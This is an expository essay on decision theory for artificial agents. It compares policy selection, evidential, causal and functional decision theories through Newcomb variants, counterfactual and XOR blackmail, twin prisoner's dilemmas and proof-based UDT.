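Slepnev's example of trouble with logical uncertainty is a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. A commenter drew a tree for it with a chance node that gives each result a probability of one half, and the best strategy in this tree is to pay. Slepnev agreed with the answer but objected to the tree, because one of its two branches describes a world in which pi has a different digit. It is unclear whether a player in that branch who calculated the digit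 by another method would get the same wrong result or whether the calculator would break. With an ordinary coin, both branches are consistent worlds, and we know roughly what each would be like. The commenter conceded that a tree determines its own best strategy but gives no reason for choosing that tree over another.

### When others reason about the agent

The restriction to one agent matters because other agents may choose what to do by reasoning about this one. The map from policies to results must then include what they would conclude under every policy, and the rules of the game may not specify this.

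The same commenter ran into this with a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to also take a second box containing $1,000. In this version, the agent can work out the prediction before choosing, so it has four policies.

| If the prediction is "one box" | If the prediction is "both boxes" | Which prediction is correct? |
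|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | "One box" |
| Take both | Take both | "Both boxes" |
| Take one | Take both | Either |
| Take both | Take one | Neither |

For the last two rows, the commenter had to write unknown probabilities into the tree. Let $y$ be the chance that the predictor predicts "one box" for an agent that always does the opposite of the prediction. This agent expects $1{,}001{,}000 \times y$ dollars, which is more than an agent that always takes one box gets if $y$ is greater than 1,000/1,001. A value that high seems unlikely, so the usual advice to take one box probably still holds. But $y$ depends on how the predictor treats an agent it can't predict correctly, and the standard statement of the problem doesn't specify that.

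Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game of Slepnev's in which a human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows little about how the agent works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and settle for 1. He writes 9, and the agent does write 1. Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor ends up with less money.

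A policy here assigns a reply to each number the agent might foresee. To help judge whether another policy would have been better, the table gives the agent's winnings from three policies against two kinds of opponent.

| Agent's policy | Opponent writes 9 regardless | Opponent foresees the policy and does the best he can against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the total to 10 | $1 | $0 |
| Always write 5 | $0 | $5 |
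| Always write 9 | $0 | $9 |

(The $0 at the top right arises because an opponent who knows that the agent will always bring the total to 10 can write 10 himself.) Against a rock with a 9 painted on it, the middle column is correct and the agent should take its dollar. Against an opponent who has read and understood the agent's code, the right-hand column is correct and the agent should write 9. The human in the story fits neither case, because he did think about the agent but had only its reputation to go on. If the agent's policy had been to write 5 whatever happened, he might have heard something different about it, or he might have heard the same thing and still written 9. The rules give the payoff for every pair of numbers but not the policy-to-outcome map, which also depends on what this man would have believed about a different agent.

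If a second agent that also selects policies takes the human's place, each agent must choose before seeing what the other has chosen. Demski compares this to coordinating by writing decisions on slips of paper with no peeking. If both choose "always write 9", both get nothing. Any two numbers that add up to 10 form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own number, so knowing that the other is rational doesn't help either player. Players who update can use experience to guess which equilibrium they are in, but an agent that chooses its policy from the prior can't.

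Demski thinks that policy selection makes the problem worse in another way. Against an opponent who updates, an agent does better by committing early and letting the opponent adapt. Two policy selectors therefore each want to commit first, but each also wants to know how the other would respond to every policy it might adopt. Choosing a policy is harder than choosing an action, and the race to commit first leaves less time to do it.

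A prior over the opponent's policies gives the agent a map from its own policies to results if the opponent chose without regard to the agent. If the opponent chose by reasoning about the agent, the prior has to include what the opponent would have chosen had the agent's policy been different, which is the information the agent was missing. Demski adds that a single agent can coordinate with itself because all its instances start from the same prior. Two separate agents may not share a prior. People's beliefs roughly agree because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, but a policy selector sets such learning aside.

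Slepnev replied that there is no best player of games with several players, because how well each player does depends on who else is playing, but that UDT still solves part of the problem. In *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he tries to enlarge that part. If all the players have the same utility function, everyone using UDT is an equilibrium that gives them the highest possible expected utility. This covers Psy-Kosh's puzzle and Dai's number-assignment game, but not the prisoner's dilemma, where the players value the same outcome differently. He concludes that an agent can use UDT in games with a shared utility function without assuming that the others do, but this doesn't seem to follow. In Dai's game, two policies tie for best, and the players get nothing if they choose different ones, even though they have the same preferences.

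Even the prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies, which looks like an easy case for a map, allows more than one. Let $u(x, y)$ be the payoff for making move $x$ against move $y$, and let $A()$ be the output of the program that both copies run. The environment can be either of these functions:

$$\text{Env}_1(x) = u(x, x) \qquad\qquad \text{Env}_2(x) = u(x, A())$$

The two functions return the same payoff for the agent's actual move, $A()$, and differ only for the move it does not make. If the program defects, both functions give 1 for defecting, but for cooperating $\text{Env}_1$ gives 2 and $\text{Env}_2$ gives 0. An agent that uses $\text{Env}_1$ cooperates and gets 2. An agent that uses $\text{Env}_2$ defects, because defecting scores higher by 1 whatever $A()$ is, and gets 1. Each agent receives the payoff that its function gives for its move, so neither ever sees evidence against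 its own function.

Given either function, the agent can compare policies without evaluating individual actions after an observation, so the weak claim for policy selection holds. The strong claim, that the agent needs no problematic counterfactual, also appears to hold, but only because whoever supplied $\text{Env}_1$ rather than $\text{Env}_2$ had already decided what would happen if the program gave an output that it does not give.

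## Causal and evidential ways of valuing a policy

$\text{Env}_1$ and $\text{Env}_2$ differ on whether the other copy's move changes with the policy, and the instruction to choose a policy doesn't determine which is right. The formula for a policy's expected utility still contains $P(E \text{ if } \pi)$, and that "if" can be read evidentially, causally or logically, just as it can for a single action.

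Meacham, whose procedure resembles Dai's, left this open on purpose. Barnett points out in an Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, that Meacham's formula for the value of a policy has a colon where others write a conditional bar or a $do$. The colon stands for whichever kind of dependence the reader thinks matters.

### Evidence from the next action, or from the whole policy

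*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends the evidential and causal readings to an agent that acts more than once. The agent acts, observes something, gets some utility from the observation, and repeats this until a fixed last step. Because the agent is part of its environment, its model of the environment, $\mu$, includes probabilities for its own actions. The model also includes a hidden state, which can influence both what the agent does and what happens to it.

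In an example with a single decision, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. Half of all agents carry it. An infected agent that is handed a kitten pets it with probability 0.8, and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and being infected is worth −10. An evidential agent treats petting as evidence of infection. It expects −7 if it pets the kitten and −2 if it doesn't, so it leaves the kitten alone. A causal agent keeps the probability of infection at one half either way. It expects −4 if it pets the kitten and −5 if it doesn't, so it pets the kitten.

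With several decisions, the evidential theory splits in two. Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed so far, $a$ the action that policy $\pi$ assigns to $h$, and $e$ what the agent observes next. Action-evidential decision theory uses only the next action as evidence:

$$V_{\text{act}}^{\pi}(ha) = \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid ha)\,\big(u(e) + V_{\text{act}}^{\pi}(hae)\big)$$

Policy-evidential decision theory also uses the rest of the policy:

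$$V_{\text{pol}}^{\pi}(ha) = \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid ha, \pi_{\text{later}})\,\big(u(e) + V_{\text{pol}}^{\pi}(hae)\big)$$

The causal and evidential theories both define the value of a policy as the utility of the next observation plus the value of whatever follows, averaged over the possible observations. Both allow only time-consistent policies, which the agent would still want to follow at every later step.

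To make the two kinds of evidential agent choose differently, Everitt and colleagues let the agent first decide whether to visit a doctor. The visit lowers the agent's utility by 4 and removes any parasite. An agent that skips it always meets a kitten if healthy, but only with probability 0.2 if infected. Neither kind of evidential agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so it makes the visit. The policy-evidential agent values skipping at about −3.5, so it stays at home. Everitt and colleagues explain that the policy-evidential agent treats its policy of not petting a kitten as evidence that it is healthy, even before a kitten appears.

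That explanation doesn't quite fit the numbers, because the formula conditions on the agent's actual sequence of actions agreeing with the policy, not on a disposition to leave kittens alone. An infected agent that never meets a kitten agrees with the policy trivially. By itself, conditioning on this agreement slightly raises the probability of infection. Skipping the doctor is worth −3.5 because the formal model gives agents that have fallen ill an extra, pointless choice, and only half of them choose as the policy says. Without this choice, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent also goes to the doctor. If a policy is instead a disposition that 80% of healthy agents and 20% of infected ones have, then learning that an agent has it lowers the probability of infection to 0.2, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. So a modeller who wants to condition on a policy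 has to say what kind of fact a policy is and how it correlates with the hidden state.

Another of their examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into the closed box before choosing. The box is equally likely to be full or empty, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value | Causal value |
|---|---|---|---|
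| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Looking is not itself evidence about the contents, so the action-evidential agent expects to see a full box half the time. The policy-evidential agent already counts its later choice of one box as evidence that the box is full, so it would expect to lose nothing by looking if it kept to that plan. But once it saw the million, it would compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. The plan is not time-consistent, and the agent avoids looking. Although it values whole policies, it is not updateless, because at each step it conditions on everything it has observed so far.

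Causal decision theory has only one extension of this kind, which replaces $\mu(e \mid ha)$ with $\mu(e \mid h, do(a))$. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on all of the policy's actions gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. Setting a future action by intervention gives the agent no evidence about the present. If a policy is only a list of actions to intervene on, a causal agent gains nothing by considering the whole list. The policy would make a difference only if it were a separate variable with effects other than the actions.

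The causal theory also requires the modeller to decide which facts belong to the hidden state. Suppose the modeller removes the hidden state and treats all the uncertainty as chance in the environment, without changing the probability of any action or observation. Both evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now behaves like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for choosing between such models.

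### Paying because a letter came

The difference between conditioning on an action and conditioning on a policy can be very expensive. In the evidential blackmail problem from Soares and Fallenstein, an artificial agent that trades shares believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains this procedure but not which case has occurred. (Later papers call the problem XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

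Suppose the letter arrives. If the agent pays, it loses $100 million and there is no scandal. If it refuses, it loses $150 million and there is a scandal. Conditioning on the action therefore favours paying, even though paying doesn't affect whether the scandal happened.

Before any letter arrives, the expected losses in millions of dollars are

$$\text{paying policy: } 0.996 \times 100 + 0.004 \times 150 = 100.2$$

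$$\text{refusing policy: } 0.996 \times 0 + 0.004 \times 150 = 0.6$$

The scandal does the same damage under both policies, but the paying policy also costs the agent $100 million whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. An evidential agent therefore refuses if it conditions on its policy but not on the letter. If it also conditions on the letter, comparing policies doesn't stop it from paying, because receiving the letter with a refusing policy still implies a scandal. A causal agent refuses in either case, because paying costs it another $100 million whatever probability it gives to the scandal.

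Philosophers have long accused evidential decision theory of "managing the news", or choosing acts that bring good news instead of good results. Ellery Eells defended it in 1984 by arguing that an agent with enough self-knowledge mostly avoids this. For example, an agent that already knows it is fond of cats learns nothing more about the parasite by petting one. Soares and Fallenstein present evidential blackmail as a case that this defence doesn't cover. The researcher has predicted the choice itself, so the news still depends on that choice even if the agent knows its inclinations beforehand.

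Choosing a policy instead of an action solves this case, assuming the policy is not evidence about the scandal. In the kitten problem, the policy is evidence about infection if infection affects the agent's dispositions. Barnett argues on these grounds that an agent should value policies by their causal effects, using the traditional version of the puzzle, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. An agent that conditions on its policy still gives up smoking to avoid evidence that it has the lesion. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli are less worried. They say that updateless evidential theory is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, and that the two seem to differ only on problems of this sort, which philosophers suspect are badly defined.

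### Blackmail by someone who has read the old code

In the virus problem, which Soares and Fallenstein call counterfactual blackmail, an agent that compares policies refuses even if it reasons purely causally. It evaluates its policy from a point before the researcher reads its code, so it counts the policy as one of the causes of the researcher's prediction.

Retro blackmail changes the timing. The researcher already has a copy of the agent's original source code. The agent knows this and has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher allows for that chance when making the prediction. The agent would do best to modify itself to refuse, since the researcher could predict this from the original code and would leave the agent alone.

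According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent does not do this, even if it compares whole policies. The researcher is examining a copy, and nothing the agent does now causally affects how the copy behaves. If the virus comes with a fixed probability $p$, refusing costs $150p$ million dollars and paying costs $100p$ million dollars, so paying looks better. Depending on what it believes about the copy, the agent might even spend 49 million dollars to avoid a patch that would make it refuse.

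The order of events matters in the same way when a causal agent commits itself in advance. In another version of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. A causal agent signs only if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, because only then will signing cause the predictor to fill the closed box. Soares and Fallenstein likewise expect a causal agent that can rewrite its own code to become one that does well when the prediction comes after the rewriting and badly when it came before.

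Evidential reasoning does not depend on the order of events in this way. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* compares what a causal and an evidential reasoner would each become if they decided to become updateless. Suppose Omega made its prediction before the change and asks for its $100 afterwards. The causal reasoner's successor doesn't pay, because becoming updateless cannot have caused the earlier prediction. The evidential reasoner's successor may pay, because becoming updateless is evidence about what Omega predicted.

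Retro blackmail shows why policy selection and logical counterfactuals are separate. Policy selection determines what the agent compares, but not what else in the world changes when the policy changes. To refuse the blackmail, the agent has to suppose that the copy's answer changes with its own, although it can't cause the copy to do anything. Soares and Fallenstein treat these as two insights behind Dai's theory. They credit the second, varying the output of the decision algorithm, to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who arrived at it independently.

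### Giving the policy its own node

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli show the two ingredients in a mechanised causal graph. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has nodes for the decision, the prediction and the payoff. The mechanised graph adds a "mechanism" node for each of these variables, which sets the variable's probability distribution given its causes. The decision's mechanism is the agent's decision rule, which is its policy when there is only one decision to make. An arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because the predictor responds to how the agent decides. Intervening on the decision cuts it off from the rule and leaves the prediction unchanged, whereas intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction.

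They then classify theories by which node the agent sets, whether it conditions or intervenes, and whether it takes its observations into account. In the table, $D$ is the decision, $\tilde{D}$ is the decision rule and $x$ is the observation. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts the million in one box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full.

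| Theory | What it maximises | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $E[U \mid D, x]$ | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Causal | $E[U \mid do(D), x]$ | Both | Both | Defect |
| Updateful functional | $E[U \mid do(D), x]$, logical graph | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | $E[U \mid \tilde{D}]$ | One box | One box | Cooperate |
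| Updateless causal | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D})]$ | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D})]$, logical graph | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An updateless agent that reasons causally leaves the visible thousand dollars behind but defects against its twin. If an agent instead uses functional decision theory but updates on what it sees, it cooperates with its twin but takes both transparent boxes. Updating is costly here. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an agent that would take both transparent boxes expects about $11,000, while one that would take only the full box expects $990,010.

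Of the three cases, only the twin case has different physical and logical graphs. In the physical graph, the source code is a common cause of both agents' policies. Intervening on one agent's policy changes what the code has compiled into on one machine and leaves the twin's policy the same. In the logical graph, the intervention changes how the code compiles wherever it runs, so an arrow leads from the agent's policy to the twin's. The formula $E[U \mid do(\tilde{D})]$ does not specify which graph to use.

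MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn what each theory requires it to know. An agent using the evidential theory can observe similar agents facing the same problem and record what they saw, what they did and what they got. The updateless version also requires knowing their decision rules, which are harder to learn because a record of what an agent did after one observation does not show what it would have done after another. For the updateless causal theory, an experimenter could assign decision rules to agents at random. The functional theory requires knowing what would happen under a logical intervention, and nobody can yet say what observation or experiment would reveal that. MacDermott and colleagues call this the theory's epistemic problem.

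Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set out the theory for single outputs. The agent's graph $G$ contains a node for the result of its own decision function, and the agent intervenes on that node:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid do(\text{FDT}(P, G) = a))\, U(o)$$

In the policy version, the function returns a complete policy instead of a single action. This can be drawn as a single policy node above all the function's separate outputs, so that one intervention sets them all. The modeller must supply the arrows out of this node, which specify which other computations change with it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, take different implementations of one function to have identical results, even counterfactually. This covers exact copies, but for other cases the theory needs a general account of counterpossibles. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles,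 Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, observes that its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

This difference matters when copies are similar but not identical. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers two agents that each run a different approximation of the same ideal theory. If each agent conditions on its own output, it treats that output as evidence about the other's, and the two cooperate when their approximations are similar enough. They defect if they intervene on their own outputs, because the other approximation is a separate computation with no arrow leading to it. A defender of functional decision theory could add an arrow, but would then need a rule for when two different programs are similar enough to need one. Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory partly because of its logical counterfactuals,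 which he thought might be unnecessary if conditioning on logical facts, in the evidential style, turned out to be enough.

### Where the policy sits in the causal order

Barnett wants to keep the policy node and dispense with the logical arrows. In policy-based causal decision theory, the graph describes only physical things. It contains a node, POLICY, that causes the agent's act and may also cause other people's predictions of it. The value of an act $a$ in a decision problem $D$ is

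$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid do(\text{POLICY} = \pi_{D,a}))\, U(o)$$

where $\pi_{D,a}$ means being the kind of agent that does $a$ in $D$. For Barnett, a policy assigns an act to each decision problem, and the description of the problem includes whatever the agent has observed.

Barnett considers three problems for any theory of this sort. One is that the agent may have no control over its policy, because the policy determines its choices. Barnett answers that a policy is just a collection of pairs of problems and acts, so an agent free to choose the acts is free to choose the policy. Another is the objection that imagining a different decision procedure changes the problem. Barnett replies that the theory still ranks the acts available in the original problem and only values them differently.

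The remaining problem is harder to answer. An agent that follows the best policy acts as though it had committed itself to that policy beforehand, and this can be foolish if it did not in fact do its part earlier. Suppose a gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to an agent. Last year the gym offered $100 off to anyone who preregistered, and she can't remember whether she did. If $p$ is the probability that she did, signing up now is worth

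$$50p - 50(1-p) = 100p - 50$$

dollars, so she should sign up only if $p$ is at least one half. But the best plan for both years is to preregister and then sign up. An agent that follows this plan signs up even if she is nearly certain that she never preregistered.

Barnett avoids this result by making the policy cover only the present choice, so $p$ is the same whether or not the agent signs up. Barnett anticipates the objection that this is ad hoc, and replies that if the agent is really uncertain about what she did last year, the policy she is choosing now does not control that past act. This seems reasonable, but it means that someone has to decide how much of an agent's life a policy covers before the formula can give any advice, and a wrong decision leads to bad advice.

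Barnett raises a related worry using a story from Derek Parfit. A robber threatens a man's family, and the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily crazy, so that threats no longer work on him. If the best policy includes what he does while drugged, a policy-based theory implies that this behaviour is rational. Barnett accepts this consequence.

Barnett rejects Soares and Fallenstein's verdict on retro blackmail. If POLICY stands for the code now running on the machine, then the researcher's copy is not among its effects and the agent pays. But if POLICY stands for the original source code, then it is a cause of both the copy's behaviour and the agent's, and a purely causal agent refuses. Barnett proposes a general rule: the node is the earliest physical thing that faithfully represents the agent's decision procedure. (In a deterministic universe, the state of the world at the beginning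 of time also determines the policy. Barnett excludes it because it neither represents nor implements the decision procedure, and the agent has no control over it.)

This rule makes the right choice depend on history. If a professor writes a decision algorithm on a whiteboard and two students each build a machine that runs it, the writing on the whiteboard is a common cause of both machines' behaviour, so the machines should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose instead that the professor only tells the students to design an agent using their favourite decision theory, and they happen to write the same algorithm without conferring. Each machine's policy node is then its own student's design, which has no effect on the other machine, so the machines should defect.

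Barnett defends this difference by arguing that the second pair of students could have written different algorithms. But the machines may be physically identical in both stories, and may know in both that their moves will match. It is hard to see why they should accept a lower payoff in the second story because of how the match came about. An agent using logical counterfactuals cooperates in both. So moving the node to the original code handles retro blackmail, where the two computations have a common physical source, but it doesn't replace the logical link when they have none.

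### Factual and counterfactual policies

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has written the competing theories in a common notation that shows what input each one needs. A functional problem consists of a map $\nu$ that gives, for each policy, a probability distribution over outcomes in which the agent's behaviour fits that policy. To compare the theories, Kosoy takes this map as given, but she acknowledges that it is unclear how to define the logical counterfactuals it represents.

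A problem is "formally causal" if any two policies give the same probability to every outcome consistent with both. Counterfactual mugging isn't formally causal. Nobody asks the agent for anything when the coin lands heads, so getting $10,000 on heads is consistent with either policy, but its probability is one half under the paying policy and zero under the refusing one.

To turn a functional problem into a causal one, the modeller has to add two things to $\nu$. One is $\beta$, the agent's probability distribution over what its own policy is. The other is a kernel $K(f, c)$, which gives a distribution over outcomes when $f$ is the agent's factual policy and $c$ is the counterfactual policy under evaluation. The kernel must be formally causal in $c$ and must agree with $\nu$ when the two policies are the same. The causal distribution for $c$ is then an average over the policies the agent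 might really have:

$$\nu_{\text{causal}}(c) = \sum_{f} \beta(f)\, K(f, c)$$

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $f$ determines what is in the closed box and $c$ determines what the agent takes. If the agent gives probability $q$ to being a one-boxer, then taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000q$ dollars and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the corresponding kernel gives the payoff $u(c, f)$. $\text{Env}_1$ uses only the cases in which $f$ and $c$ are equal, while $\text{Env}_2$ fixes $f$ at $A()$. The original map does not cover the cases in which $f$ and $c$ differ, so the modeller has to get those from another source. An evidential translation needs only $\beta$, because it never varies $f$ and $c$ separately.

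One of Kosoy's examples shows how much can depend on $\beta$, even for an agent that compares whole policies. Omega tosses a coin and shows the agent the result, and the agent presses A, B or C. Button C always pays $3. Buttons A and B pay $4 if Omega predicts that the agent would have pressed the same button after the opposite result, and nothing otherwise. The best policies are "always A" and "always B". But a causal agent that considers all possible policies equally likely to be its own chooses "always C". It assigns each button a one in three chance of being the one it would have pressed after the opposite result, so it values A and B at only about $1.33. Considering "always A" as a whole doesn't help, because the prediction depends on the factual policy and the agent varies only the counterfactual one. Kosoy's evidential agent, which updates at each decision, makes the same choice. If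 either agent then becomes confident that it always presses C, its belief is correct and it keeps pressing C.

Kosoy's own proposal, disambiguative decision theory, replaces the separate counterfactuals with one imprecise belief, roughly a set of probability distributions, and needs neither $\beta$ nor $K$. Kosoy proves that it agrees with the functional theory once a problem repeats often enough, if the problem is "stable". A problem is stable when, for some best policy, any other policy that would always produce behaviour consistent with it is just as good. Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor is not stable. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million finds an empty box, and nothing it does there distinguishes it from an agent that would have taken only the million. If Omega sometimes fills the box for such agents anyway, their choices show what they do on seeing the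 million, and with enough repetition Kosoy's theory recommends taking one box.

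## The objection that the agent can compute only one policy

Kosoy's map and Barnett's POLICY node both let the agent's policy take any value. But if the agent is a deterministic program, it can output only one policy, and critics of policy selection base an objection on this. Let $A()$ now stand for the whole policy that the program outputs.

1. The agent is a deterministic program, $A$, so its code fixes its output.
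2. $A$ outputs exactly one policy, $\pi^{*}$.
3. For every other policy $\pi$, the statement "$A() = \pi$" is therefore false as a matter of logic, and no different course of events could have made it true.
4. To find that $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy, $A$ has to score the others, and the score of $\pi$ is the expected utility if $A() = \pi$.
5. So $A$ has to reason from a logical falsehood, just as it did when it compared actions.

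The objection is easiest to see when the agent can receive only one observation, as in the five-and-ten problem, because each policy is then just an action. "If $A() = 10$ then $U() = 0$" is therefore already a claim about a policy, and the proof that leads the agent to take the five works unchanged.

With two actions and three possible observations, there are eight policies. The agent can compute only one of them, $\pi^{*}$, so the other seven are impossible. An agent that compares actions makes one false supposition for each observation, or three in all. If its other answers stay fixed, each of these amounts to supposing that it has a policy that differs from $\pi^{*}$ in one entry. An agent that compares policies must consider those three impossible policies and also the four that differ in two or three entries. With ten observations, it must consider 1,023 impossible policies, while the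 agent that compares actions considers ten impossible actions. These counts make policy selection look worse than it is, since in classical logic one contradiction already implies everything, but they show that it still requires impossible suppositions.

Asking what would happen if the agent used a different decision procedure does not avoid the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of their theory that goes through a list of decision functions, estimates how well the agent would do with each, and imitates the best. The function that carries out this search, $d$, is not on the list, but its output is what the predictor in Newcomb's problem has predicted. To see the benefit of taking one box, the agent must imagine every predictor of $d$ predicting as if $d$ behaved like some other function, which is again a false supposition about $d$.

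The alternative programs cause no trouble if the universe is a function that takes the agent's program as its input. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, notes that one can then prove what the universe returns for each program without assuming anything impossible, since each program does output what the proof assumes. This is the designer's position again. Benson-Tilsen nevertheless studies statements about what $A$ itself outputs, because he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. For such an agent, the world already contains $A$, possibly in several places.

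### Setting a node to a policy it does not have

Soares and Fallenstein try two ways of giving "if $A() = \pi$" a precise meaning. One uses a graph much like the one in functional decision theory, with a node for the agent's algorithm. To score a policy, the agent sets this node to $\pi$, follows the effects along the arrows, and records the expected utility.

This avoids the contradiction because the graph contains no axioms from which one could deduce that the node must equal $\pi^{*}$. The agent can therefore set the node to another value, just as it can set any other node. This method still requires someone to decide where the graph's arrows go.

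Drawing an arrow to every copy of the agent's algorithm is hard if the agent's model of the world describes molecules, and it would still miss the opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time, because this opponent is not a copy. Its program takes the agent's move and uses a random variable, $X$, to decide whether to match it, so the right graph has arrows to the opponent's move from both $A()$ and $X$. An agent that draws arrows only to exact copies treats the opponent's probability of cooperating as fixed, so it defects and gets 1.4 instead of the 1.6 it would get by cooperating.

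That opponent's program at least refers to $A$. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai mentions programs with looser connections, such as one that returns the same output as the agent on only some inputs. Suppose the agent can receive three observations and another program always agrees with it on two of them. Changing the agent's policy on either of those two should change the other program's behaviour, but changing it only on the third should not. The graph therefore has to show which entries of the policy affect each program. Other agents may rely on a rough model of $A$ that contains none of its code, and Soares and Fallenstein have no general rule for such agents.

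Correlation doesn't provide such a rule. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both happen to be pink. If the one in Paris had been green, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink. But if both are working out the same sum and that sum had a different answer, both would display the different answer.

It is also unclear how far a logical change should spread. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336 and nothing else in arithmetic changed, then 1048 + 6288 would still be 7336, so the order of addition would matter. If the usual laws of arithmetic still held, then 7336 would equal 7337, subtracting 7336 from both would give 0 = 1, and every sum would equal every number. A useful counterfactual has to lie somewhere between these extremes. "Suppose $A()$ were $\pi$" raises the same problem, but the falsehood is harder to see because working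 out what $A$ does takes longer than adding two numbers.

### Searching for proofs about policies

The environment can itself be a program, $E()$, that computes the outcome, but the agent $A$ can't learn the outcome by running it, because $E()$ contains $A$. If $A$ ran $E()$, then $E()$ would run $A$, which would run $E()$ again, and neither would ever finish. *From halting oracles to modal logic* notes that a universe can run the agent inside it, but the agent has to find out about the universe by abstract reasoning, for example by proving things.

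Soares and Fallenstein's other attempt, proof-based UDT, does this with Peano arithmetic, or PA, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. The agent has a list of possible outcomes and a list of policies, and runs this search:

```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each policy π:
        if PA proves "A() = π → E() = o":
            return π
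return the first policy on the list
```

The outer loop starts with the best outcome. The inner loop goes through the policies, and the third line checks whether PA proves that outputting $\pi$ leads to that outcome. If so, the agent returns $\pi$. If no policy passes, it tries the next-best outcome. The last line provides a default in case PA proves none of these statements.

In the prisoner's dilemma between copies, the outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search begins with 3, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. No proof shows that either policy leads to 3, because both players run the same program. The search then moves on to 2, finds a proof that "cooperate" leads there, and returns "cooperate". An agent using the same method refuses to pay in retro blackmail. Nobody has to find the copies beforehand, because a proof about $E()$ has to account for every copy, wherever it is and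 whatever language it is written in.

Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that the search has limits. To know whether a proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will ever stop. They accept this because they want to define the best policy and don't expect anyone to compute it this way. There may also be no proof in PA for the agent to find. Against the 80% opponent, neither move guarantees an outcome, so unless $E()$ returns an expected utility, the agent falls back on the first policy on its list. The search can fail for the same reason if other agents in the environment are looking for proofs about this one.

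A much simpler example causes a more serious problem. Let the policies be High, Med and Low, which lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1. Let $A$ be "const Low", a program that always outputs Low, and use the search to find out which policy would be best for it. Suppose Med comes before High on the list. The search begins by looking for a proof that "$A() = \text{Med}$" leads to 3. PA can prove that $A()$ is not Med by reading the program's only line, so it also proves the vacuous conditional

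$$A() = \text{Med} \rightarrow E() = 3$$

and the search returns Med, which is really worth 2. If High had come first, the answer would have been correct, but only because of the order of the list. Add an outcome of 1,000 that no policy can produce, and PA proves that Med and High both lead to it.

In the five-and-ten problem, a vacuous conditional makes the policy that the agent rejects look bad, whereas here it makes a policy that the agent cannot compute look as good as possible. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether const Low is complex enough to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one. But it is normal to say that a program like const Low would have done better with another policy, and a definition of the best policy should account for such claims.

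### Why the search works on itself

The agent does better if $A$ is this same search applied to its own code. Suppose PA could prove that $A()$ is not $\pi$. Then PA would also prove, vacuously, that "$A() = \pi$" leads to the best outcome on the list, so the search would stop at that outcome. It could not return $\pi$, because PA would then have proved something false, and we assume that PA never does. So it would have to return a different policy that also provably leads to the best outcome. Since the agent really does output that policy, the conditional about it is not vacuous, and the agent gets the best outcome.

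So either the agent gets the best outcome on its list or PA cannot rule out any of its policies. Soares and Fallenstein credit Benson-Tilsen with this result. In the second case, all but one of the statements "$A() = \pi$" are still false, but PA is too weak to refute them. For instance, to prove that the agent cooperates with its copy, PA would have to prove that the search for a payoff of 3 fails. This requires proving that certain statements have no proof in PA, which PA cannot do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

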